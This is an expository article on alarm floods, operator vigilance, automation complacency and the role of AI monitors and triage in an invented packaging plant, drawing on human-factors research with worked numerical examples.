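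Ignoring alarms can be reasonable. Suppose a visit takes the operator three minutes, and missing a real fault means someone spends 20 minutes taking pallets apart. If 28 percent of alarms are real, each visit prevents nearly six minutes of that work on average, but if only 4 percent are real, it prevents less than one. Visits save time overall only if more than 15 percent of alarms are real. Below that, telling the operator to take alarms more seriously would waste time, and the plant should fix the monitor instead.

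Trust in a monitor has two parts, which researchers call "compliance" and "reliance". Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well when it is silent. An operator can have a lot of one and little of the other, such as someone who responds to every alarm but also keeps opening the guard on quiet lines, which shows high compliance and low reliance.

A monitor's sensitivity affects how much the operator should trust its alarms and its silence. Designers often set alarm limits cautiously because they fear a missed event more than a false alarm. This makes silence more trustworthy and alarms less so. By contrast, the alarms from Klaeger's best combination of detection methods were usually right, but it missed about half of the defects, so its silence would be weak evidence that there were none.

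At the invented plant, the monitor misses 5 percent of folded flaps, or about two every five shifts across the eight lines. When it raises no alarm, there is almost never a fault, but some bad cartons will still get through. For each kind of alarm, the plant should give operators both the share of alarms that are real and the share of faults the monitor misses. Operators can't judge from a single accuracy figure when to act on an alarm or when to check the lines themselves.

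### Repeats, delays and deadbands

The easiest improvement is usually to find the few alarms that sound most often. *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, which VanCamp wrote for a control-system supplier, describes a common pattern in which ten sources out of many thousands produce about 80 percent of all alarms. The Sasol floods were also repetitive, with only about 30 distinct alarms among 110 in ten minutes.

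Many repeated alarms are "chattering", which means they switch on and off as a reading hovers around its limit. VanCamp gives three activations in a minute as the usual criterion. One fix is a deadband, a gap between the value that raises an alarm and the value that clears it. If the alarm for low glue temperature comes on at 160 degrees and clears only at 163, small fluctuations around 160 no longer set it off repeatedly. But if the deadband is too wide, the alarm stays on after the glue has recovered, and the operator gets no new signal when the temperature drops again.

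Another cure is to delay the alarm until the next check and raise it only if the monitor still detects the fault. Suppose folded flaps now come in runs that last for at least two checks. If errors at successive checks were independent, this rule would cut the false-positive rate from 0.5 percent to 0.0025 percent, or about one false alarm every ten shifts across the eight lines. Detection would fall from 95 to 90 percent, and nearly all remaining alarms would be real.

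That is too good to expect, because false positives often have a lasting cause. A shadow on the camera lens, for instance, will probably still be there a minute later. The plant can estimate the real gain by applying the new rule to old images.

The delay also uses up part of the response time budget. A free operator has 70 seconds to spare for the crooked labels on line 5, so waiting a minute for a second check would leave only 10 seconds. For weak glue, with a budget of two hours, a five-minute delay would hardly matter. Each alarm therefore needs its own delay, even though a single setting for the whole monitor is easier to configure.

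### One alarm for one cause

A single fault can also set off several different alarms. In VanCamp's example, a pump shuts down unexpectedly and triggers separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure. On a packaging line, a conveyor jam might set off alarms from the blocked machine upstream and from the palletiser, which is receiving no cartons, as well as the jam alarm, which is the only one that shows the operator where to go.

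Software can hold back the other two alarms while the jam lasts, but one of them may have a separate cause. If the palletiser's sensor failed during the jam and its alarm stayed hidden, the operator would restart the line and wonder why nothing was stacking. The software should therefore show any alarm that is still active shortly after the operator clears the jam.

Grouping is most valuable across lines. When the compressed air fails, one alarm reading "low air pressure, all lines" could replace the 32. The supplier of a single line is unlikely to build this in because it sees only its own machines, so the plant has to pay for the work separately. Software can do some of the analysis. Herdt describes a study that measured how much information alarms shared and traced 282 alarms in three days to two main variables. Such methods find patterns in past data and may wrongly group alarms from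 a new combination of faults, so the operator needs to be able to open the group and see the individual alarms.

Some alarms are false only at certain times. During start-up the glue is cold and the conveyors are empty, and both conditions would be abnormal an hour later. The control system can apply different alarm limits during start-up and normal running, provided it reliably detects when the line changes from one to the other. If an operator silences an alarm by hand, it should come back on automatically after a set time. Otherwise the next shift could run line 6 all night without a working glue alarm.

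### Priorities and degrees of confidence

Priorities show the operator which alarm to answer first. The usual guidance is that about 80 percent of alarms should be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. VanCamp recommends setting priority by the severity of the consequence and the time available to prevent it. He warns against imagining a chain of further failures after the first, because almost any fault then looks critical.

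The alarms from all eight lines have to share one priority scale. If each supplier rates its own machines, a paper jam in one supplier's labeller may rank above a leaning stack on another's palletiser. Setting priorities also has a drawback, because in the Louisiana experiments both students and professionals kept up with urgent alarms by spending less time on the rest. If an alarm stays at the bottom of the list on every busy shift, nobody is answering it, and the plant should find another way to deal with that fault.

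An alarm's priority reflects how bad a fault would be, but not how likely the fault is to exist. AI monitors usually calculate a confidence score, which the plant can use to grade the alarms. Suppose the folded-flap monitor sounds the horn only when its confidence score is very high, and at that setting it catches 70 percent of the faults with a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent. Cases with lower scores appear silently on the screen with a picture.

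| | Horn | Silent notice with picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults a shift | 5.6 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| False detections a shift | 1.9 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| Share that are real | 75% | 10% | 28% |

If the operator can judge a picture in 20 seconds and walks over only when the fault is real, handling the alarms takes about 35 minutes a shift instead of 80. The operator also has more reason to trust the horn. The time saved depends on whether the operator can confirm the fault from the picture, which might be possible for a folded flap but wouldn't be for weak glue.

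The operator may stop looking at the silent notices, since nine-tenths of them are false. Two bad cartons or batches per shift would then get through, in addition to those the monitor misses. Someone has to be responsible for reviewing the notices, and it could be a quality inspector rather than the operator. Confidence scores can also be systematically wrong. A monitor trained on dry white cardboard may assign high confidence to wrong results when the plant switches to brown. The plant should check the share of real faults in each grade every month and after any change of material.

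### AI triage

A more ambitious idea is to have a second layer of AI read the alarms, investigate them and decide which ones reach a person. Cybersecurity teams have gone furthest with this because they receive far more alerts than they can read. A 2023 survey by a security vendor, cited by Conklin and colleagues, found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on two-thirds of them.

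Conklin and colleagues propose software that adjusts the alerts it shows to how busy the operator is. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who has to watch for cyberattacks while also helping to operate the combat system. The software would estimate the sailor's workload from data the vessel already records, such as depth, manoeuvres and the number of nearby ships, and would separately estimate the danger of an attack. When the sailor is busy, it would handle more of the minor alerts by itself and show only the riskiest ones. When an attack is more likely, it would show more alerts, however busy the sailor is.

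A packaging plant could copy this easily, since its control system tracks how many lines are stopped and whether one is starting up. For example, it could postpone notices about retry counts until fewer than three lines are down. The principle isn't entirely new, as the 2024 edition of EEMUA 191 has a section on automatic alarm load shedding. But Conklin and colleagues present a design without results. Their central claim, which they call a hypothesis, is that such data can predict how well a person will review alerts. It concerns submarines and security alerts, so it is even less certain to hold in a factory.

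There is little field evidence. Conklin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues as the only long-term study of analysts working with language models in a live security centre. The analysts used the models to interpret alerts and gather context, but seldom to make the final decision. Singh and colleagues recommended that such software present evidence rather than recommendations. In a factory, this would mean showing the operator the image of the flap beside an image of the last good one, instead of the message "reject carton".

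Operators may also like adaptive alarms that don't help them. Herdt tested software that used eye tracking to make an alarm less conspicuous if the person had already been watching the reading that triggered it. The 24 participants preferred this to ordinary alarms but did no better at the control task they were performing at the same time. A plant that tries AI triage should therefore measure missed faults and response times separately from operators' approval.

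The main danger is that triage hides a real fault. Suppose it removes 80 percent of the false folded-flap alarms but also 5 percent of the real ones. The operator would receive 11 alarms a shift instead of 27, and 65 percent of them would be real. However, the number of faults that nobody is alerted to would almost double, from 0.4 to 0.8 a shift. The operator would also find these faults harder to notice, because they would have good reason to trust the alarms they receive.

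Conklin and colleagues recognise this risk and require two safeguards. The software must keep every alert it handled alone, so that somebody can inspect the decision later, and it must regularly send a sample to a person for review. They also warn that an overloaded operator may approve whatever the software decides.

At the invented plant, triage would hide about 16 alarms a shift. An inspector auditing them at 20 seconds per picture could look at all of them in little more than five minutes, so the plant would not need to rely on a sample until the volume was much larger. The inspector should do the audit before the lorry leaves, while the plant can still hold back a bad pallet.

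## Planning for lapses in long periods of watching

An alarm can reach an operator who is busy with something else, but an operator has to be looking already to notice weak glue or a doubtful picture from the AI monitor. People who watch for something rare catch less of it as time goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They have studied it for more than 75 years, mostly in laboratories, and still disagree about its causes and how much it occurs in real jobs.

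### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British radar observers on patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch, although they were well trained and had good reason to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes the test Mackworth built. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white dial in equal steps, one a second, and occasionally skipped a step, which the observer had to report. Skips came roughly every two minutes. Shalev gives the rate as 12 in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 in half an hour.

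According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, observers' accuracy in detecting skips in Mackworth's experiments fell by about 10 percent after half an hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. Observers who took a half-hour break after their first half-hour recovered completely. Another group also had to listen for a telephone, which lowered their detection overall. The only call came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. A third group had a second display and were told to expect more skips when an aircraft on it entered a danger zone, but this made no difference. The telephone call may therefore have helped because it interrupted the watch, whatever the caller said.

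Later studies found the same decline, but its size varies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the whole field, reproduces curves from three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent in one, and from around 70 percent to just over 50 percent in the other two. According to a 1974 review, the decline ends after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss occurs in the first 15.

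Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a newer review, also led by Sharpe, which found that performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes among military, medical and nuclear staff, air traffic controllers and lifeguards. The review's very large effect sizes do not justify the paper's conclusion that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. The measure used, partial eta squared, leaves out stable differences between people, so a high value means that nearly everyone declined in a similar way, and the decline could still be small.

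### A missed fault or an unreported one

An inspector watching cartons go by can catch fewer bad ones for two quite different reasons. Bad cartons may have become harder to tell from good ones, or the inspector may now want stronger evidence before pulling a carton out. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting the good cartons that the inspector rejects by mistake. Sensitivity is

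d′ = z(share of bad cartons caught) − z(share of good cartons rejected).

Here z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent gives 0, 84 percent gives 1 and 16 percent gives −1. The criterion, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It rises as the inspector becomes more reluctant to reject. The figures below are invented.

| Inspector | Bad cartons caught | Good cartons rejected | d′ | c |
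|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| More reluctant | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Less sensitive | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Thinking of something else 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

All three later inspectors miss the same number of bad cartons, but they need different remedies. Telling the reluctant one how many bad cartons to expect might help. The less sensitive one needs better light or a slower belt, and the one whose attention lapses needs a break. That inspector judges cartons as well as ever when paying attention, but the formulas give a mixture of lower sensitivity and greater reluctance. Klein and Feltmate warn that such lapses are hard to tell apart from changes in sensitivity or reluctance.

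Since researchers first applied the theory to watchkeeping, they have disagreed about whether people become more reluctant to report signals or less sensitive to them. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found growing reluctance, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman reconciled many of the results in 1979. His participants listened to sounds at 15 or 30 a minute. They grew more reluctant in every condition, but their sensitivity fell only when the sounds came at the faster rate and they had to compare each one with a standard from memory. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority, with a median effect of about half a standard deviation.

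Some of that loss may be an artefact. In many modern tests people make almost no false reports. When they become more cautious, their correct reports fall but their false ones can't fall any further, so their calculated sensitivity drops. Thomson and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the problem by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals. Some of the other words were animals without four legs, and these near misses drew more false reports. When they compared only the targets with the near misses, people still grew more cautious but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier literature. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals, which makes it easier to separate caution, lost sensitivity and lapses, and found all three. Another team applied the method to a large set of older data and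 found lapses where there had appeared to be a loss of sensitivity.

Growing reluctance to report faults is therefore the best-supported of the three, and it is often reasonable. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that people begin by expecting too many signals and gradually match their reports to the true rate. An AI controller that makes faults rarer will also make the operator less ready to report them. After a month without weak glue, the operator is more likely to pass a flap that feels slightly loose.

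Parasuraman's result suggests two precautions for demanding visual checks. One is to mount a good carton beside the inspection point, so that the inspector can compare each carton with it instead of relying on memory. The other is to limit the number of items inspected per minute. Each line in the invented plant packs 20 cartons a minute, which is between Parasuraman's two rates, but anyone watching two lines on one screen would see 40.

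### Three explanations and a quiet shift

The psychologist Joel Warm held that sustained watching is hard mental work and uses up a limited resource. People tend to find laboratory vigilance tests demanding and stressful, and See and colleagues found that performance fell more in harder tests. If Warm is right, a long run of difficult judgements on a quiet shift, such as an hour of deciding whether flaps in pictures are folded, should do more harm than an hour in which nothing needs judging.

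Others blame lapses on underload, which means having so little to do that the mind wanders. If they are right, lapses are more likely in uneventful hours, and some extra work, or a jam on line 2, would help the operator watch the other lines.

Another possibility is that people weigh the effort of watching against what they gain from it, and watch less closely when they gain little. Even a well-rested operator would then neglect lines where checks never find anything, but would do better when a supervisor asked for results or the end of the shift was near. Mackworth's telephone call fits this account or underload better than depletion, since a call can hardly restore a used-up resource.

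Experiments with several displays leave open whether depletion or underload explains lapses. When Jerison gave people three displays to watch, their detection began to fall from the first signals, which fits depletion. Adams and his colleagues had people watch between six and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although people missed signals throughout. That result fits underload. Klein and Feltmate expect both explanations to be partly true, in proportions that differ from task to task. A plant can keep periods of difficult inspection short and follow them with a different kind of work, which should help under either explanation.

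### Two hours with four simulated aircraft

In one of the closest experiments to a quiet shift with several lines, 131 psychology students at the University of Central Florida each supervised four simulated uncrewed aircraft for two hours. Tasks of several kinds arrived at about two a minute. The two most important involved examining pictures. In one, students counted green diamonds among other shapes. In the harder one, they checked whether software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked only slightly different from friendly ones. The software suggested an answer each time, and the student had 20 or 30 seconds to accept or change it. The suggestions were right 87 percent of the time for one group and 60 percent for the other.

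With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank pictures stayed fairly steady for 45 minutes and then declined for an hour. It was about two standard deviations below its starting level between 90 and 105 minutes, then recovered fully in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable software, the largest drop was about half as big. Accuracy at counting diamonds fluctuated in the first hour and declined little in the second. Students also let more pictures time out after the first 45 minutes. They reported much less engagement at the end than at the start, but no more distress, and they rated the workload as low.

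As time passed, the students accepted the software's suggestions on the tank pictures less often, even in the group whose software was usually right. The researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more. Perhaps the students stopped evaluating the advice because it was extra work.

Mackworth's observers watched one dial for one kind of signal, without help. The students switched between tasks, acted on what they saw and could let a picture wait for a few seconds. That variety may explain why their decline started later than in a classic test, but it didn't prevent the decline. The recovery near the end favours an explanation based on effort, because the students could see on the map that the mission was almost over.

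The exact timing deserves less weight than the difference between the two groups, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. Each student judged only seven to nine pictures of each sort in a quarter of an hour, and the software's accuracy varied slightly from one period to the next, so a few hard pictures or a run of bad advice could look like fatigue. The students also had no operational experience. In a packaging plant, the nearest equivalent is an operator who reviews the AI monitor's doubtful pictures all shift, and an inaccurate AI monitor would make that job longer and harder to sustain.

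### Operators who look for trouble

Some researchers think the laboratory work has little to do with real control rooms, because a test with a pointer on a blank dial leaves out the problem solving that operators do. Müller and Oehm summarise the case made by Moray and Haudegond, and by Mumaw and colleagues, who studied how nuclear plant operators monitor. Rather than wait for a signal, these operators work out what the plant is doing that day, decide which readings matter, and compare them with what they expect. An alarm that would be critical in normal running may mean nothing during maintenance. At handover they note the values most likely to cause trouble and follow those closely. They can estimate from the pressure drop across a filter when it will need cleaning, long before any alarm sounds.

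Hancock makes a related criticism of the tests, attributing the decrement to displays that bore people and give them no control over what happens. An experiment with simulated aircraft supports him, because the decrement disappeared when people could use the mouse to destroy each threat they detected. Others have pointed out that people with monitoring jobs often get breaks from the screen that laboratory participants do not.

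These are strong objections, and they apply to most of a packaging operator's day. But the problem was first seen in trained observers at war, not in a laboratory, and the occupational studies that Sharpe and colleagues cite also found declines. Müller and Oehm also report that control room operators rely on alarms to detect faults, rather than checking every reading continuously. Active monitoring helps operators understand the plant, but it doesn't guarantee that they'll notice a silent fault in a part they weren't thinking about. It also depends on having something to investigate. Warm answered his critics that automation moves people from controlling a process to watching it, however good the display.

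Müller and Oehm treat some production jobs, such as the biscuit inspector's, as vigilance tasks. Other jobs on a packaging floor vary a lot.

| Job | Resemblance to the clock test |
|---|---|
| Picking broken biscuits off a belt for a whole shift | Close, though the defects are far more frequent |
| Reviewing the AI monitor's doubtful pictures in long batches | Close |
| Watching healthy lines on a screen in another building | Close, unless the operator has readings to investigate |
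| Pulling a glued flap on each line every hour | Slight, because the operator goes and tests something |
| Starting up a line after a change of carton | Slight |
| Clearing jams and refilling magazines | None |

At the invented plant's present rates, an operator with four lines gets a call every eight or nine minutes and rarely watches for half an hour without interruption. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, so the jams may even help. If better controllers cut the calls to one per line in 300 minutes of running, the same operator would wait about 75 minutes between calls, and the job would be much more like Mackworth's task.

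### Length of watch, breaks and rotation

Sharpe and colleagues point out that no agreed standard limits how long someone may monitor continuously. The laboratory results support a limit of about half an hour for continuous inspection, and perhaps 15 minutes where the defects are hard to see. Such a limit makes little sense for a whole shift on the floor, where the work keeps changing. If watches are short, the person needs another job to go to, and somebody else may have to take over the inspection.

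Breaks have better experimental support than most remedies. Mackworth tested half-hour breaks and Jenkins tested 30-second ones. Colquhoun found that a short rest helped on a task resembling industrial inspection, and McCormack found that response times improved more after a longer interruption. None of these experiments establishes the best break length for a factory. A ten-minute break every hour takes 80 minutes out of an eight-hour shift, and on four lines slightly more than one call arrives during each break on average. Someone else has to cover those calls, or the operator will spend the break listening for the alarm horn.

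Rotation is a plausible remedy, but there is less direct evidence for it. Sharpe and colleagues list it among the measures that researchers still need to compare in realistic simulations. An operator who switches from one picture screen to another still makes the same judgements, so this probably helps less than moving from a screen to the floor. Suppose two operators share the invented plant's eight lines, one watching screens and the other answering all the calls, and swap every half-hour. The one on the floor would be busy 77 percent of the time before doing any glue checks, which is above the planning ceiling. Swapping with a quality inspector would avoid this, but the operator and inspector would each need training in the other's job. If each of the 15 handovers in a shift takes two minutes, each person also loses half an hour. Shorter handovers would save time, but the person leaving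 might not mention an open fault.

### Night shifts

Sharpe and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists took longer and made less accurate diagnoses after overnight shifts, and in which US Navy sailors who slept badly had more lapses of attention. In older experiments, Wilkinson could detect the effect of one lost night's sleep only with long, unstimulating tests. When he made the task more complex or more stimulating, the effect disappeared.

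Plant managers should therefore worry most about the quietest work at night. They could leave until morning any pictures that don't affect the night's deliveries, or have the night operator walk to checks more often. Leaving pictures delays the release of pallets, which take up floor space while they wait, and extra checks reduce the number of lines one person can serve. Wilkinson's result doesn't show that a busy night is safe, because his tests lasted hours, while fatigue at Texas City had built up over weeks of 12-hour shifts.

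Caffeine reduces the decline but doesn't eliminate it, according to Sharpe and colleagues. They think it is more likely to delay or slow the decline than to raise the level a person can sustain, though the evidence is limited. Caffeine is cheap, but a plant can't rely on it when planning staffing, and coffee late in a night shift may disrupt sleep afterwards.

### Checking rounds and other useful work

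A checking round replaces waiting with a task that has a beginning and an end. The evidence for it is indirect and comes from the experiment in which people could act on threats and from the studies of control room operators. Its main advantage is that an operator whose mind has wandered for 40 minutes will still find the weak glue if the next round starts on time and includes pulling a flap. Operators should record a result that they can get only by doing the test, such as the force at which the flap opens, because they could tick a box without doing it. The staffing calculation already includes the time for these rounds.

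Secondary work has mixed results. In 1959 Bakan found that people on watch missed fewer signals when they had an extra job that kept them attentive. But Mackworth's observers did worse while they waited for the telephone, and Loeb and colleagues found that greater mental demands stop helping beyond a fairly low level. The students with the simulated aircraft had plenty of other tasks, and their performance still declined. Suitable work should be easy to drop and bring the operator closer to the process. Tracing repeated stops is suitable, unlike filling in a long spreadsheet while facing away from the lines. Operators respond more slowly if the extra job becomes absorbing.

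Feedback is also worth including, since Mackworth found that it could reduce or even remove the decline. An experimenter knows about every signal, but factory staff learn of a missed fault only when somebody finds it later or has planted it on purpose. Whenever quality staff trace a bad pallet to an operator's shift, they can at least show the operator the pallet and the picture or reading that could have revealed the fault.

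### Devices that track alertness

The brain and pupil sensors that researchers use to measure workload can also detect signs of tiredness or disengagement, as can software that interprets eye movements. Sharpe and colleagues are enthusiastic about combining these tools with automation that adapts to the operator's state, but they know of no safety-critical field with validated standards for the evidence required before anyone relies on such systems. In a factory, changing light and operators walking away from the camera add further difficulties. Operators may also resent having their eyes recorded all shift. A drowsiness warning on a night shift achieves little if nobody can take over.

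A reaction-time test is simpler. In the psychomotor vigilance task, a timer appears at irregular intervals and the person stops it as fast as possible. Responses of half a second or more usually count as lapses. Versions as short as three minutes can detect the effect of a short night's sleep. A plant could offer a three-minute version before a night shift, provided it had decided beforehand what to do about a bad score. However, a good score is weak evidence of how alert the operator will be five hours later.

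Jenkins's experiment suggests a way to track attention during the shift without new equipment. His participants also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. When they responded quickly, they also detected the pointer signals best and made fewer false reports. The plant's software could record how long the operator takes to acknowledge routine on-screen notices, and compare the times at the start and end of a quiet period. It should exclude periods when a line is stopped, because an operator with both hands in the cartoner will be slow to press a button however alert they are.

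## Keeping the operator able to catch the automation's failures

An alert operator can still miss a failure because they have stopped expecting one. Suppose the AI monitor on line 5 has caught every crooked label for three months. The operator gradually stops checking labels by eye, and when the monitor misses a bad roll, nobody notices until a customer complains. This is automation complacency if the operator was checking less than the monitor's reliability warranted. A related problem is automation bias, in which the operator follows automated advice, or takes the absence of an alarm as proof that all is well, instead of checking for themselves.

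### Missed faults in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran the best-known experiments on how well people catch automation's failures. Forty people took part in a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The participants had to catch the faults the software missed.

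In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe in more detail what seems to be the first of these experiments. Each of the 24 participants faced 16 gauge faults every ten minutes. The software always caught 14 of the 16 for some participants and always nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates every ten minutes. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

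People with the alternating software soon caught more than 80 percent of the faults it missed. People with constant software caught far fewer, although both groups had done about equally well when they watched the gauges without help. When the software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

Within the constant group, it made no difference whether the software missed two or seven faults in ten minutes. But with about six people at each rate, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. In the 1993 paper, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very well, however reliable the software was. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having other work to do, which an operator with several packaging lines always has.

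Even the better software failed every five minutes on average, while the monitor for folded flaps in the invented plant misses about two faults in five shifts. Bailey and Scerbo tested more realistic reliability in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007) and found that it severely impaired monitoring, which declined further as people gained experience with the system. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman let the automation fail only once in a session, and people were more likely to miss the failure if it came late. Time on task probably explains part of that result.

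### Attention goes to the other work

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and attributed complacency to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks attends more to the manual ones and less to the one that seems to run by itself. On a packaging floor, an operator clearing a jam on line 2 may not check the labels on line 5 if they have been fine all week.

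The review found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and teams were also susceptible. This makes sense if the problem is competition for attention. Warning operators about complacency doesn't give them more time, and each week that the monitor works reliably gives them more reason to think checking is unnecessary.

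The flight simulator results only partly support this explanation. If people with constant software had moved their attention to steering and fuel, they might have done better at those tasks. They did not, though the measures may have been too coarse to detect a gain. The participants also knew that the software was imperfect, and the experimenters had told them to catch what it missed. But the experimenters had also told them to focus on steering and fuel, which explains some of the neglect. People who had no other task performed well, and this is stronger evidence that competing work matters.

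Managers who want better checking should therefore reduce the work that competes with it. In the invented plant, an operator supervising four lines has time for the glue checks, but one supervising eight does not, and training cannot make up for the lack of time.

### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. Nobody can look at everything at once, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure proves complacency only if the person was checking less often than the best strategy required. On its page *Complacency*, the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance quotes their warning that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

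Suppose line 7 occasionally produces cartons with weak corners, which a person can find only by squeezing one. A check takes two minutes. The fault begins once in 160 hours of running, and each hour that it goes unnoticed costs 40 minutes of sorting, whether in the warehouse or at the customer's. With a check every T hours, the fault goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the total cost in minutes of work per hour of running is

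2/T + (1/160) × 40 × T/2.

The first part is the time spent checking and the second is the time spent sorting. The total is lowest at T = 4 hours, when each part comes to half a minute. Checking every hour would more than double the total, to about 2.1 minutes. If the same fault began once in ten hours, an hourly check would be best.

On the reliable line, then, a sensible operator squeezes a carton twice a shift. If the pallets leave two hours after packing, half of these faults will cause some bad cartons to ship before anyone finds the fault. The operator did nothing wrong, but an investigator who knew only about the bad delivery might well blame complacency.

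The best interval depends heavily on the cost of a missed fault. If the customer rejects whole loads and each unnoticed hour costs 16 times as much, the operator should check every hour after all. The operator may not know this cost, because they do the two-minute check but somebody else deals with the customer. The plant should therefore set the interval itself and tell the operator what a missed fault costs. An operator who then skips checks is complacent in Moray and Inagaki's sense if they had time for them, but overloaded if they skipped them because three lines were down.

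*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies similar reasoning to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, and the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In earlier experimental data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others but became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The model's result depends on the penalties chosen, and in the carton example the best interval does change with the fault rate. Still, the result weakens the case that the original participants were complacent rather than still learning how to divide their attention.

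The distinction also matters after an accident. Aerossurance reports that British rail investigators reviewed track-worker accidents and incidents back to 2005 and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification, applied in 75 percent of cases. In one near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster, a team had walked back along a line open to trains without trouble and assumed they could do the same after lunch. They all agreed afterwards that they had been complacent. But classifying an incident as complacency doesn't identify what to change. A packaging plant would learn more by comparing how often the operator checked with how often they should have, and finding out what else needed their attention at the time.

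### Three displays of unequal reliability

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment closer to the job of supervising several lines. In a simulator for uncrewed aircraft, 96 people each monitored three automated displays at once. The automation was 70 percent reliable on one display, 85 percent on another and 95 percent on the third. Everyone worked under both low and high workloads.

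In one study, participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention to the automation's error, while a miss leaves everything looking normal. High workload made participants worse at detecting both. Detection hardly varied with the reliability of the display, and eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention almost equally among the three displays.

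Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, where people form one level of trust for the whole system instead of judging each part separately. If that also happens in a factory, seven dependable lines could make an operator trust an eighth whose AI controller is new and poorly tuned. Or the eighth line could make the operator doubt the other seven and check them needlessly.

Dividing attention equally among displays is worse than the best division, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose three displays each make 100 decisions, of which 30, 15 and 5 are wrong, and people catch 60 percent of the errors on each. They then miss 12, 6 and 2 errors, so most of the missed errors come from the least reliable display. But by the square-root rule for dividing looks among lines, the best division would give that display 47 percent of the looks, compared with 33 percent under equal division.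 If all errors are equally serious, the total loss is only about 12 percent higher under equal division than under the best one.

The fact that people looked at all the displays equally is therefore weak evidence of system-wide trust by itself. They may have done so because it was nearly as good and much easier, or because they hadn't yet learned which display was worst. A packaging operator would eventually learn which was worst, but software updates and new materials can change that without any visible sign on the line.

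A plant can make differences in reliability easier to see by showing how many faults each line's monitor missed last month, as found by later inspection. It can also assign extra checks to a less reliable line instead of relying on the operator's impression of it. Giving one operator lines of similar reliability would help too, because the same level of trust would then be about right for all of them. A second person could supervise a newly installed line until its controller is working consistently.

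### Losing the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a more basic problem, which is that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then rely on the same people to take over when the automation fails. She called such contradictions the ironies of automation. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic don't you think* (2018) quotes two of them: the designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems, and the operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that the designer couldn't automate.

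The people who train an AI controller decide which data it learns from and which settings it may use, so their mistakes become faults on the line. At the invented plant, the operator is left with tasks such as refilling magazines, pulling flaps and working out why a controller that has run well for six months is suddenly producing weak cartons. The last is the hardest, and the operator no longer makes the easier adjustments that would have prepared them for it.

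Bainbridge separates the manual skill needed to steady a process from the thinking needed to diagnose it. She cites studies of process operators who had to move a plant to a new level of output. Experienced operators made few adjustments and moved the output smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. A beginner adjusting glue temperature would overshoot in the same way, because the heater responds slowly and they would turn it up again when they saw no change.

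Such skills fade without use. People also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) notes. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*, reports that people resume control more slowly when they are doing several things at once. A plant that times the response to a fault should therefore test somebody who has been working on other lines and hasn't adjusted the relevant setting by hand for a few months.

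*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people generally did better in routine work and had a lower workload. When the automation failed, however, they did worse and had a poorer grasp of what was going on (situation awareness). These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond supplying information and began to choose or carry out actions.

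An AI monitor that reports a folded flap is on the safer side of that boundary, while an AI controller that changes the glue pressure without asking is beyond it. AI controllers may still be worth installing, because they help during every hour of routine operation and the loss comes only with a failure. But a plant that installs one has to plan for the failure separately. In particular, it should test whether an operator can still take over before using the lower routine workload to justify more lines per operator.

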